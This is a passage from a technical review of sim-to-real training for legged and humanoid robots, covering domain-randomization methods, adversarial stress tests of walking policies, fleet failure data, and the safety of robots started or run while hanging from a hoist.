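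They tested the resulting policies on a G1 and on a Go2 carrying 4.7 kg, and report gains of 42% to 63% over the comparison methods. The tasks included precise jumps and weaving between poles without measuring the robot's position, where small modelling errors accumulate. Gains on ordinary walking could well be smaller.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar need on Spot, even though they randomized motor stiffness, damping and friction. Their first policy struggled on three legs because the simulator had the wrong torque limits. They recorded that policy running on the robot, estimated the knee motors' limits by hand, refined them with CMA-ES, and continued training. The new policy could stand still on three legs for more than 10 minutes, while the old one often had to make corrective movements.

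*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different method, also without torque sensors. It fits a motor model to recorded motion using a simulator that calculates how a small change in each parameter changes the result, so the search has to try fewer values.

### Narrow ranges or wide ones

The case for narrow ranges depends on these measurements. If a developer knows the trunk's mass to within a few hundred grams, training on errors of 5 kg wastes effort and can slow the robot down. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises developers to measure first, then randomize around the remaining uncertainty. It also advises them to respect dependencies between parameters, because implausible combinations can teach the policy the wrong behavior. A heavier trunk normally has more inertia,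 so a simulator that draws the two separately can produce unrealistic bodies.

One reason to choose wide ranges is that measuring the robot can't determine every condition it will face. Sobanbabu and colleagues can estimate the trunk's inertia, but floor friction depends on where the owner takes the robot. Measurements also become outdated when a robot gains equipment, as Hwangbo and colleagues' ANYmal did, and a policy for a whole product line has to handle differences between individual robots.

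Measuring also requires recordings, which are hard to get from a robot that cannot yet walk, whereas randomization needs no data from the robot. Xie and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that policies that adapt to difficult terrain need varied training, but that the variation should be in the surroundings rather than in the robot's own parameters.

A developer could therefore combine the two approaches, using narrow ranges for the robot's own properties and wide ones for floors and loads. None of the experiments above directly compares that combination with using wide ranges for everything.

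### Ranges that widen during training

Wide ranges are hardest for a policy that can barely stand, so developers can apply a curriculum to the ranges as well as to the terrain. Nie and colleagues do this for the G1's commands and sensor noise. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* does it for nearly the whole randomization table, using one number $c$ between 0 and 1 for each simulated copy of the robot.

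If the robot finishes an episode without falling and its average speed error is below 0.4 m/s, $c$ rises by 0.01. Otherwise it falls by 0.01. Each range starts at its midpoint and widens in proportion to $c$. For static friction, which ends at 0.05 to 2.0, the range is:

$$1.025 - 0.975\,c\ \le\ \mu\ \le\ 1.025 + 0.975\,c$$

| $c$ | Static friction | Steepest slope a foot can hold at the lowest friction | Motor strength | Largest push per axis |
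|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.025 only | 46° | ×1.0 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.78 to 1.27 | 38° | ×0.88 to 1.13 | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.54 to 1.51 | 28° | ×0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.75 | 0.29 to 1.76 | 16° | ×0.63 to 1.38 | 0.75 m/s |
| 1 | 0.05 to 2.0 | 3° | ×0.5 to 1.5 | 1.0 m/s |

A robot that succeeds in every episode needs 100 episodes to reach the full ranges. With a success rate $p$, $c$ changes by an average of $0.01(2p-1)$ per episode, so a robot that succeeds 60% of the time needs about 500 episodes. If episodes last 20 seconds, each simulated copy of the humanoid goes through about 1,000 in the whole run.

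When the success rate is 50%, $c$ stops rising on average. If the full ranges are too hard, each copy settles at a difficulty where it fails about half the time. The printed ranges are then wider than what the policy practised, because they are the limits at $c=1$, which training may never have reached.

Controlling every range with a single number also links unrelated quantities. If weak motors cause most of the failures, the friction range stays narrow too, even if the policy could handle much more slippery floors.

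### Testing the ends of each range

*Automatic domain randomization* (ADR) gives each end of each range its own test. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced it at OpenAI in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Training starts with a single value for every quantity, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one quantity and one end of its range, such as the lowest friction.
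2. Fix that quantity at that end, draw all the others from their current ranges, and run the policy.
3. Once enough results for that end have accumulated, average them.
4. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outwards by a small step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it.

Suppose the friction range has reached 0.54 to 1.51, as it does at $c=0.5$ in the curriculum above, and the step is 0.02. If the policy does well in the episodes with friction at exactly 0.54, the range becomes 0.52 to 1.51. The lower end keeps falling until the scores drop. If many of the test episodes include 15-degree slopes, the scores should drop at around 0.27, the tangent of 15 degrees, where the feet start to slide. The upper end can still rise, and the ranges for mass and delay can still widen.

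Testing a controller at the ends of a range can reveal rare failures that a good average score would hide. In a range from 0.27 to 1.51, only about 2% of uniform random draws fall within 0.02 of the lower end, so failures there barely change the average.

Akkaya and colleagues used ADR to train a policy with memory for a human-like robot hand. The hand solved a Rubik's Cube in 20% of attempts when the scramble needed the maximum number of turns, and in 60% when it needed about half as many. They also tested the policy with a rubber glove on the hand, with two fingers tied together, and while nudging the cube with a stuffed giraffe. It had trained on none of these but still managed most of the movements, though less well than usual.

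This is some of the strongest evidence that very broad training can carry over to conditions developers did not specify, but it comes from a robot hand on a fixed base. Dropping a cube does not make the hand fall over, whereas losing balance for half a second may end a legged robot's attempt.

### The widest distribution that still succeeds

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) express the same aim as a single optimization problem in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, a method known as DORAEMON. They look for the most spread-out distribution $\rho$ of simulator settings in which the policy still succeeds often enough:

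$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathcal{H}(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\mu\sim\rho}[\text{success}]\ \ge\ \alpha$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of spread, and $\alpha$ is the required success rate. For a quantity drawn uniformly from a range, the entropy is the natural logarithm of the range's width, so doubling any range adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the entropy. A second constraint limits how far the distribution can move in one update, which keeps the policy from facing settings it has never trained on. If the success rate falls below $\alpha$, the algorithm moves the distribution back towards settings where the policy succeeds.

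The constraint applies to the average over the whole distribution, so a policy can satisfy it despite failures that ADR would detect. Suppose a policy always succeeds when friction is at least 0.3 and always fails below that, and the upper end of the range is 1.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, the lower end can drop to about 0.17, because the part where the policy fails makes up only a tenth of the range. The policy would then meet its target but fall on every tile with a friction of 0.2. Further training in those conditions may fix this, but the constraint doesn't require it.

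Tiboni and colleagues tested the method on standard simulated control tasks and on a real robot arm that pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass, but not on a real legged robot.

### Ranges proposed by a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to choose the ranges in *DrEureka*. GPT-4 first writes a reward formula, and the researchers use it to train an initial policy in the ordinary way. They then change one physical setting at a time and record the interval over which that policy still works. They give these intervals to GPT-4, which selects the settings to randomize and proposes several sets of ranges. Finally, they train a policy with each set.

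The interval test bases the language model's suggestions on simulator results. If the initial policy walks at any friction of 0.3 or higher, for example, GPT-4 receives 0.3 as the lower limit. Because the test changes only one setting at a time, it does not show whether the policy can handle low friction and weak motors together. The intervals also reflect the conditions in which the initial policy works, which may differ from those the robot will meet.

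The method produced policies that ran on a real Go1, including one that let the robot balance and walk on top of a yoga ball, whose bouncy surface is hard to simulate. Of the six recent papers sampled above, only *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* widens its ranges automatically, and none describes using a language model, ADR or DORAEMON to set them.

### Every method starts from a list

The six methods differ in how they set the width of a range, but each of them needs someone to name the quantities first.

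| Method | What the developer supplies | What decides the width |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuning | quantities and ranges | trials on the robot, or an earlier paper |
| Measurement | a model of the robot with named parameters | how well simulated motion matches recordings |
| Curriculum | quantities and final ranges | no fall, and speed close to the command |
| ADR | quantities, starting values, score thresholds | task score at each end of a range |
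| DORAEMON | quantities, definition of success, success rate | share of attempts that succeed |
| DrEureka | quantities the simulator can change | task score of an initial policy, then GPT-4 |

If the list of randomized quantities omits an upward force on the trunk, ADR has no range for that force whose ends it can test, and DORAEMON cannot increase entropy by varying it. GPT-4 could suggest the force only if the researchers let it add quantities to the simulator.

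Cha and colleagues show mathematically why widening the ranges of a fixed list of parameters has limits. They rearrange the equation of motion so that every parameter change appears as an extra torque on the joints and an extra force on the body. The parameters a simulator exposes can produce only certain patterns of extra torque. If the difference between simulation and reality follows another pattern, no range for these parameters covers it.

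They tested this by adding springs to every joint of the simulated TOCABI, which pulled the joint back towards its starting angle with a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian. No policy had been trained with these springs. Of three policies trained with ordinary randomization, two collapsed and the third did not move forward. All three fell on a real gym mat 6 cm thick.

Their alternative adds random disturbances, so the developer does not have to name the quantities to vary. In half of the simulated copies, a small neural network with random weights takes the robot's state as input and adds torques of up to 50 Nm to the joints and forces of up to 80 N to the body. The weights change each episode, so the pattern of disturbances does too. Policies trained this way walked against the springs at 0.36 m/s when commanded to walk at 0.8 m/s, and all of them crossed the mat. But the developer still chooses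 the maximum torque and force, and 80 N is 8% of the robot's weight, too little to lift it.

Developers also use ordinary tasks to decide how wide the ranges should be. Xie and colleagues counted a policy as robust if it kept its balance for 10 seconds, and other groups score speed, jumps or copied movements. If a developer did randomize a lifting force, these tests would be a poor measure of how the policy handled it. For example, the curriculum rule in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws* requires no fall and an average speed error below 0.4 m/s. A robot hanging in place in the air has not fallen, and its speed error equals the commanded speed. The episode would therefore count as a success at a command of 0.3 m/s, however violently the legs moved, and as a failure at 1 m/s, even if they stayed perfectly still.

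## How do developers find out what training missed?

Most papers measure a policy's robustness by running it many times in simulation and counting the successes. The test conditions usually come from the training ranges or slightly beyond them, so the score can't reveal a kind of condition that the developer left out. For example, if no simulated robot is ever held by the trunk, the tests can't reveal a fall caused by holding it there. Developers therefore also use a second simulator, algorithms that search for failures, physical tests and reports from robots in use.

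### Scores from the training ranges

Some evaluations cover a narrower range of conditions than the training did. *Learning Asynchronous Upper-body Task-space Trajectory Tracking Policy for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trained its policy with friction from 0.3 to 1.6, delays of up to 40 milliseconds and a push of up to 1 m/s every five seconds. It turned off all of this randomization for the evaluation, where the policy completed 2,026 of 2,048 runs, or 98.9%. With that many runs, the success rate is accurate to within about half a percentage point, but only under those fixed conditions. *CrossBFM* (2026), on sharing one set of skills among different humanoids, and *PHUMA* (2025), a dataset of humanoid movements, describe the same practice. Fixed conditions make it easier to compare two methods, but they show little about robustness.

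Other groups test on wider ranges than they trained on, as Cha and colleagues did for some of their tests on TOCABI. This shows how much more slippery the floor can get before the robot falls, but it still varies only the quantities that were randomized in training. Cha and colleagues also tested with joint springs and a gym mat, which were not among those quantities, because they thought to include them.

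### Checking the physics

Developers often run the policy in a second simulator next. Dong and colleagues trained in NVIDIA's Isaac Gym and tested in MuJoCo, which they present as a way to verify robustness. They applied forces of 10 to 50 N to the hands while the robot walked, and pushed the body with 250 N for 0.2 seconds. That push delivers 50 newton-seconds, enough to change a 35 kg humanoid's velocity by 1.4 m/s.

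Testing in a second simulator can reveal that a policy relies on how the first one calculates contacts, as BumbleBee's lower success rate in MuJoCo suggests. But a second simulator does not add missing scenarios, because MuJoCo contains a rope or a hand only if the developer puts one there.

Developers can also compare simulated data with recordings from the real robot. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one set of readings would have to move to match the other. If every real knee speed were 0.5 radians per second above its simulated counterpart, the distance would be 0.5. The researchers then adjusted unknown simulator settings to reduce the difference, and their policies ran at over 5.2 m/s, more than three times the top speed of Spot's standard controller. Such a comparison covers only what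 the robot did while recording, so if nobody lifted it, the recordings contain no information about being lifted.

### Searching for failures

A random test estimates how a policy does on average, while a search looks for the worst case. Let $S(\pi,\delta)$ be 1 if policy $\pi$ survives a sequence of disturbances $\delta$, and 0 if it fails. The two quantities are:

$$\text{random test: }\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\rho}\big[S(\pi,\delta)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{search: }\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta}\ S(\pi,\delta)$$

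Here $\rho$ is the distribution from which the tester draws disturbances, and $\Delta$ is the set of all disturbances the search may use.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a second neural network, the *adversary*, to make a simulated ANYmal fall. In their simplest case, a policy trained with Rudin and colleagues' public code walked on flat ground at 0.4 m/s. The adversary could push the trunk horizontally with up to 100 N along each axis and could change the force at every control step. They compared it with four standard push tests, which used the same range of forces:

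- a constant push of random size and direction
- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum size in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a random push lasting 0.2 seconds

None of the standard tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but the adversary always did. The short push is fairly mild, since 100 N for 0.2 seconds changes the velocity of a 50 kg robot by only 0.4 m/s. The other three tests change too slowly to push the robot one way and then the other within one stride.

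Random pushes that changed faster would still rarely produce a sequence that makes the robot fall. A version of the adversary that could act only five times a second, and could also change the robot's sideways and turning commands, made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average, or about seven choices. If each push had to point into the right quarter of all directions, a random sequence of seven would succeed once in $4^7$, or about 16,000, attempts. A test with 1,000 random sequences would then have a 6% chance of including one that worked.

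The adversary learns by the same trial and error as a walking policy, but with a different goal:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

- $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ costs the adversary a point for every step on which the robot has not failed.
- $r^{\text{aux}}_t$ gives it smaller rewards for tilting the robot, shaking it or overloading its motors, so it can make progress before it causes its first fall.
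- The last term penalizes large weights $\theta_i$ in the adversary's network, which keeps the disturbances from jumping between extremes. Smooth disturbances are more like real ones.

A simpler goal for the adversary would be to minimize the walking policy's own reward. When Shi and colleagues tried this, the robot did not fall. Their explanation is that a fallen robot scores zero, while one that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, so the adversary does better by keeping it upright.

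They also attacked a much stronger ANYmal controller, which the winning team had used in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. This adversary could change the user's commands by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second, add up to 3 degrees of error to the robot's estimate of its tilt, and apply forces of up to 15 N to the feet. No single one of these could make the robot fall, but any two together could. Tests that vary one condition at a time would therefore have missed the problem.

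The researchers repeated the attack on the real robot, using only the commands and tilt errors because they could not reproduce the forces accurately. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance when tilt errors were allowed to reach 3 degrees but stayed up when they were capped at 2 degrees. Motion capture showed that the robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, even on a flat indoor floor.

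A successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen, because real errors are unlikely to arrive in the most harmful order. According to *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026), adaptive stress testing tries to address this by searching for failures that are also likely to occur.

### Training on the failures

An adversary can also supply training data. Shi and colleagues continued training the competition controller, giving each simulated robot a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They warn that a higher probability can make a policy too cautious. After this training, a newly trained adversary failed to make the robot fall, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees. The average speed error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains.

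On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance and the retrained one did not. Training against the adversary therefore helped even on the mattress, which the adversary could not simulate.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues applied a similar method to the Unitree G1 in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (2025). Their adversary changed sensor readings, joint targets, motor gains and torques within the same limits as the ordinary randomization. The table shows how often each policy completed its task.

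| How the policy trained | Success under random changes | Success under the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Against the adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The policy trained with ordinary randomization failed every time against the adversary, even though the adversary stayed within the policy's training ranges. The policy's 94.4% score on random draws did not predict these failures. The 95.7% in the last row may be too favourable if that policy was tested against the same adversary it trained against. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary to check this.

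Zhang, Cao and colleagues also penalized their adversary slightly for each time step on which it attacked. Without a penalty, an adversary disturbs the robot constantly, and the policy becomes more cautious everywhere. With the penalty, the adversary attacked briefly as the robot started to climb stairs and not at all on flat ground. When they varied the penalty in training a policy that imitates whole-body movements, a medium value worked best, because a very high penalty made attacks too rare to teach the policy much.

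The developers tested each policy on the real G1, 20 times on each of five surfaces. The policy trained with randomization completed 64 of 100 attempts, and the one trained against the adversary completed 90. The improvement on gravel alone, from 14 to 18 out of 20, could be chance, but the overall difference is too large to be chance.

The gains may be smaller when the force is constant. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) applied a constant force to a two-legged robot's torso. Adversarial training raised the average time before a fall by about 15%, from 8.48 to 9.71 (presumably seconds).

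Retraining also fixes only the weaknesses that the adversary has found. Shi and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a policy with pushes only from roughly the front and back. An adversary found that the policy fell when pushed to one side. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes but still fell when pushed to the other side, which took a second adversary to find. Each search tends to settle on a single way of causing a fall, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee that repeated searches will find every weakness.

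### Kicks, tugs and outdoor walks

Researchers usually finish by shoving and tugging the real robot and walking it over grass, gravel and slopes. These tests include real contact, soft ground and motor heat, which simulators often get wrong, but researchers tend to choose tests that the robot can pass without damage. For example, Shi and colleagues attacked their real robot only on flat ground and stopped each run before the robot hit the floor.

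People also struggle to find weaknesses by hand. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated robot fall, using a joystick to push it and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and only three succeeded. Their average times to a fall ranged from 4.0 to 11.5 seconds.

Choosing policies by their recovery time after a push also favours those that step back quickly and firmly, which can make the pull harder when a person is gripping the robot. *ADP* (2026) pushed a simulated humanoid from four directions and measured how long its speed and tilt took to return to near normal. After one sideways push of 3.0 m/s, the robot needed about 1 to 1.5 seconds. This measure assumes that the push is over. If someone holds the robot in place while it has a command to walk, its speed error never shrinks, and it never counts as recovered.

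Longer outdoor trials can reveal problems that nobody planned for, such as robots getting caught in forest vegetation, examples of which researchers have collected in a dataset discussed later. But a few hours outdoors will rarely include a mishap that happens once in 1,000 hours.

### Failures from robots in use

Companies with large fleets see many more of these mishaps. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company tested the learned part of Spot's controller for software version 4.0. The learned part works with a conventional controller, which still handles much of the walking.

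The company ran the new policy in simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, such as by lowering the friction until the robot could no longer walk reliably. It checked that the policy improved in some scenarios without getting worse in hundreds of others. It then installed the policy on a group of Spots inside the company that together run for more than 2,000 hours a week, on different floors and stairs and in simulated weather. Engineers review the logs and add any fall they can reproduce in simulation to the training or evaluation set.

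Even 2,000 hours of robot operation a week produces too few falls to compare two controllers quickly. Boston Dynamics puts the earlier controller's average time between falls at hundreds of hours. If it was 300 hours, the fleet's robots would fall about seven times a week, and a new policy that averaged 400 hours would reduce that to five. Over ten weeks, the totals would be about 67 and 50, a difference that could still be due to chance. By recreating individual falls in simulation, engineers can learn from each one without waiting for enough data to compare the totals.

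A failure reaches the training set only if someone records it and the simulator can reproduce it. A slip on a wet floor is easy to recreate by lowering the friction, but a leg tangled in brambles may never be included. The company says retraining covers "failure modes we've already seen". If engineers put the same fall into both the training and evaluation sets, the evaluation becomes circular again, because it only checks whether the policy learned that particular fall.

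Customers will encounter some conditions that an internal fleet does not. Boston Dynamics' description of its fleet tests does not mention people lifting or holding the robot, though the tests may include this. In a separate article, the company wrote that with 1,100 Spots in use, falls happen "both more frequently, and more visibly". The same article mentions a viral clip of Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid. Some viewers suggested that the robot had switched itself off because of the nature of its work, which Agility denied to the Associated Press. That denial does not show whether Agility later recreated the failure for training.

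### What a search can find

An adversary can only find failures that its allowed actions can cause.

| Adversary | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, simple policy | horizontal force on the trunk, up to 100 N per axis |
| Shi and colleagues, competition controller | commands, tilt estimate, forces of up to 15 N on the feet |
| Zhang, Cao and colleagues, G1 | sensor readings, height map, joint targets, motor gains and torques |

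The adversary in the first row can react to the robot's movement, so it could imitate a weak hand dragging on the trunk. It can't lift the robot, twist it or hold one of its legs. If the adversary in the second row pushed all four feet upward at once, the total force would be 60 N, about an eighth of a 50 kg robot's weight. The adversary in the third row applies no outside force.

Adding a grip to the adversary's actions would not be enough, because the adversary's score also determines which failures it finds. Shi and colleagues' adversary loses a point for every step the robot goes without failing, and failure mainly means falling or hitting the trunk on something. A firm grip can keep a robot upright, so this adversary would learn to let go. If the robot kicked hard in someone's arms without falling, the search would record no failure.

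Shi and colleagues found other kinds of failure by changing the weights in the adversary's score. One version of the adversary made the trunk collide with a front leg, and another pushed a knee motor past its torque limit. A developer looking for dangerous ways a robot might react to being held would need to simulate the grip and reward the adversary when the robot's legs move fast or hit hard.

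## What happens when a robot is lifted, suspended or carried?

Developers usually switch on humanoid robots while the robots hang from a hoist, so these robots spend more time off the ground than their training conditions reflect. Hanging is therefore better documented than most conditions omitted from training. Manufacturers publish procedures for it, and at least one research group has trained a policy for it.

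### Why hanging is unfamiliar to a walking policy

A walking policy corrects a forward tilt by stepping forward. The floor then pushes back on the foot and brings the trunk upright. A hanging robot has no floor to push against, so the same step rocks the body a little but hardly changes the tilt. The sensors still show a tilt, so the policy commands another correction. The legs also move further than they would on the ground, where the load on a joint keeps it short of its target. A knee with a stiffness of 100 Nm per radian that carries 30 Nm on the ground needs a target 0.3 radians (17 degrees) beyond its actual angle. In the air, the knee swings through nearly all of those 17 degrees.

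Leg movements can also make the robot swing more widely on its rope, as a child's legs do on a playground swing. A robot whose centre of mass hangs 1.2 m below the hook swings back and forth about once every 2.2 seconds.

The robot loses its grip on the floor gradually as a hoist takes up its weight. If the rope pulls upward with force $T$ on a robot of mass $m$, the feet can push sideways with at most:

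$$|f_t| \le \mu\,(mg - T)$$

With a friction coefficient of 0.6, a standing 47 kg humanoid can push sideways against the ground with up to 277 N. If a rope carries 80% of its weight, the limit drops to 55 N, and the foot may slide during a step that would normally stop a fall.

### Starting up from a hoist

Manufacturers avoid the problem by having operators start the balance controller last. MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1 User Manual*, from a German distributor of the H1 humanoid, gives the following order:

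1. The operator ties a rope to the robot's shoulders, hangs it from a frame and raises it.
2. The operator switches on both batteries and waits for the ankles to reach their end stops, then for another 30 seconds.
3. The robot goes into damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement, and then into ready mode, in which the joints move slowly to a fixed posture.
4. The operator lowers the robot until its feet touch the ground and its body is steady.
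5. The operator starts motion mode, and the robot marches in place.
6. The operator switches to standing mode, lowers the hook and removes the rope.

Until the fifth step, the motors only resist movement or hold a set posture, so the legs should not react to the rope swinging.

Other companies use much the same order. Unitree (2024) has operators power on the smaller G1 with its feet clear of the floor, lower it, and only then start the control program. AgiBot requires both of the X2's feet to be fully on the ground and the rope to be slack before the operator turns on the balancing mode. Fourier has developers wait until its GR2 humanoid stands firmly before starting a learned walking policy.

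Research code follows the same routine. In *trackerLabDeploy unitree*, a guide to running policies on real robots, the joints start limp and move to a default pose, and the user lowers the hoist before starting motion control. *FALCON*, a humanoid controller trained with strong forces on its hands, also requires users to make sure the feet touch the ground first. This suggests that training with hand forces may not prepare the controller to run while the robot hangs.

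According to MYBOTSHOP, developers who want to run their own software on the H1 must first put the robot into a special mode while it hangs in damping mode. They can then start a new policy without lowering the robot. If they skip the special mode, the built-in program keeps sending commands, which can conflict with the new ones and make the robot jitter. A robot can therefore shake on a hoist because of conflicting commands rather than its training.

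Shutting down carries a similar risk. The operator attaches the rope to the standing robot, raises the hook until the rope is tight, and then switches to damping mode. The balance controller may still be running as the rope tightens, so raising the hook too far before switching could lift the robot with its controller active.

An older Unitree manual advises developers who command the motors directly to hang the robot high enough that its straightened legs can't reach the floor. This prevents damage when testing one joint at a time, but it is the wrong setup for a policy that needs contact with the floor to balance.

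### The two crane videos of 2025

In July 2025, Cix Liv of REK, a company that stages robot fights, posted a video of a humanoid thrashing on a crane until the crane fell over. Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that it narrowly missed people nearby. Liv blamed human error, writing that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground."

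A full-body policy controls the arms as well as the legs. The evidence for Liv's explanation is thin, although it fits the physics of a hanging robot and he had some reason to know what his team had been running. Ngo notes that nobody had independently verified the clip and that some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Liv's post asked people to make it go viral so that he could pay for repairs. Neither Ngo nor Dynamic Business' *How a humanoid robot had a meltdown during lab testing session* reports any logs or training settings. Dynamic Business describes a feedback loop in the balance system, but this is its own reading of Liv's remark. Both reports identify the robot as a Unitree H1.

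If Liv is right, a simulation test could have revealed the problem beforehand. The MuJoCo test in *unitree rl lab*, Unitree's public training code, begins with the simulated robot hanging from an elastic band. Developers lower its feet to the ground, start the policy and then remove the band. Starting the policy before lowering the feet would show how the robot behaves in the air, without putting anyone at risk.

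The other video, from May 2025, is harder to interpret. The blog Boing Boing describes it as purported CCTV footage of an H1 hanging from a crane by a cable and flailing its arms near two workers. One worker pulls the crane back, and the robot stops moving once it hangs in the air. Ngo places the incident in a Chinese factory. No one has established a cause, though Boing Boing guesses at coding or sensor errors.

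The May robot stopped when it left the ground, while the July robot reportedly thrashed because its feet were in the air. The May robot's feet may have been dragging on the floor, with the cable carrying part of its weight, and the trouble may have ended when they lifted off it. Someone may also have cut the power at that moment. Conflicting commands, like those MYBOTSHOP describes, are another possible cause. The descriptions of the footage aren't enough to determine which of these happened, so the May video is weak evidence about untrained conditions.

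The videos also show little about how often such failures happen, since people rarely share videos of robots starting up normally. If the July video is genuine, it shows that a hoist built to catch a falling robot may not hold one that is thrashing.

### HAFO: putting the rope into training

HAFO (Dong et al., November 2025) trained a humanoid to cope with being suspended. During training, the virtual spring and damper described earlier pull on the simulated robot's body, and the simulator controls the pull by moving the spring's anchor point. If the stiffness were 1,000 N/m, an anchor 17 cm above the attachment point would carry half the weight of a 35 kg robot, and one 34 cm above it would carry all of it.

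Training starts with weak forces and increases them gradually. It also varies the attachment points and timing, which keeps the policy from relying on a single pattern of pulling. The simulated rope is still an approximation, because the spring equation as written pushes the body down if the body rises above the anchor, which a real rope cannot do.

One network controls the legs and another controls the upper body, and both receive readings from the whole robot. Neither receives the size of the outside force, so they have to respond to its effects on the joints and the body's rotation. The critics, which are needed only in training, do receive the force.

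The reward changes when the rope pulls:

| What the reward measures | Rope slack | Rope pulling |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed and turning rate | up to 10 points | nothing |
| Keeping the leg joints near their normal angles | nothing | up to 3 points |
| Following the upper-body movement | up to 4 points | up to 4 points |
| Wrong body height, rolling and pitching | extra penalties | no extra penalties |
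| High torque, fast joints, abrupt commands | ordinary penalties | extra penalties |

The leg term is $3\exp(-e^2/0.25)$, where $e^2$ is the sum of the squared joint errors. If each of the 12 leg joints is 0.1 radians from its normal angle, the robot receives about 1.9 points. At 0.3 radians it receives only 0.04, so a robot that thrashes its legs loses nearly all of this reward.

As Dong and colleagues write, the finished controller switches between walking and hanging without predefined switching logic, but its training reward contains such a switch. The developers decided that a hanging robot should keep its legs still, and the policy learned to recognise from its sensors when it is hanging. The switch in the reward turns on at any force above zero, so a light pull on a walking robot removes its reward for keeping up its speed.

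The randomization table in *HAFO* covers friction, motor gains, trunk mass, link mass, centre of mass and delay. It omits the rope force, which is the paper's main subject. Several of its ranges match those Zhang and colleagues used for their stair-climbing G1. A reader comparing only the two tables could not tell that the *HAFO* robot had trained while hanging.

#### Results in simulation

Dong and colleagues compared five controllers on a simulated rope. The action-change score measures how abruptly the commands change, so lower values mean smoother control.

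| Controller | Action-change score | Upper-body tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned legs, arms sent their targets directly | 2.49 ± 2.38 | 0.27 ± 0.11 rad |
| Learned legs, fixed upper body | 5.66 ± 4.50 | 0.29 ± 0.15 rad |
| HAFO without force training | 4.52 ± 1.77 | 1.16 ± 0.66 rad |
| HAFO without the second network | 1.60 ± 0.49 | 0.27 ± 0.24 rad |
| Full HAFO | 0.38 ± 0.16 | 0.20 ± 0.04 rad |

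The paper's text gives the full method a tracking error of 0.38 and a smoothness score of 0.20, but its table has these two numbers the other way round. The table is probably right, because the real robot scored 0.21 for tracking and 0.43 for smoothness while working on a rope.

The third row is the most informative because that controller has the same two networks as the full one but was not trained with outside forces. Its commands were about 12 times as abrupt as the full controller's, and it followed the arm movements worse than any other controller. The controller in the fourth row had the force training and scored 1.60, lower than the three controllers without it. Exposure to the force therefore seems to matter more than the number of networks. The first controller's score varies by almost as much as its average, so it was probably fairly calm in some runs and violent in others, which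 a short test on a hoist could easily miss.

In the simulated comparison, policies without force training became erratic on a rope. This broadly supports Liv's account of the July video, but it doesn't show that his policy would have become erratic too.

#### Results on real robots

The researchers started the HAFO controller on a real Unitree G1 while the robot hung from a rope, which the usual start-up order avoids. The robot settled quickly, with a smoothness score of 0.19 and a tracking error of 0.13 radians. They also tested a sequence in which a rope lifted the robot, an operator controlled its arms remotely while it hung, and the robot then landed and stood on two feet. Only HAFO completed the sequence. The comparison controller reacted to the rope's normal swinging as if the robot were losing its balance, and its corrections caused violent oscillations.

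In other demonstrations, the robot cleaned a window while hanging from ropes and kept walking after a rope lifted it onto a platform. Dong and colleagues report averages but not the number of attempts, so it is hard to estimate how often the controller would fail. They claim that HAFO is the first locomotion controller to operate stably and start safely on a rope. They also ran HAFO on the 70 kg H1-2, a larger humanoid, but only in simulation.

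The force training did not seem to make ordinary walking noticeably worse. With a 1 kg load in each hand, the real G1's speed error was 0.41 with the full method, 0.44 without force training and 0.50 with the simpler controller whose arms received their targets directly. The first two errors are too close to show a difference.

### Using the legs in the air

A hanging robot can correct its orientation if its policy has learned to do so. Olsen, Malczyk and Alexis (2025), in *Olympus*, trained a 13.8 kg four-legged robot to turn its body during long jumps on Mars. The robot does this by swinging its legs while they are extended and returning them while they are folded. When the legs swing through an angle $\theta$ relative to the body, the body turns the other way by:

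$$\Delta\phi = -\,\theta\,\frac{I_{\text{legs}}}{I_{\text{body}} + I_{\text{legs}}}$$

Here $I$ is rotational inertia, which is larger when the legs are extended. Suppose the legs have half the body's inertia when extended and a tenth when folded. A 90-degree swing with extended legs turns the body by 30 degrees, and the return stroke with folded legs turns it back by about 8. The body turns a net 22 degrees per cycle, so a quarter turn takes about four cycles.

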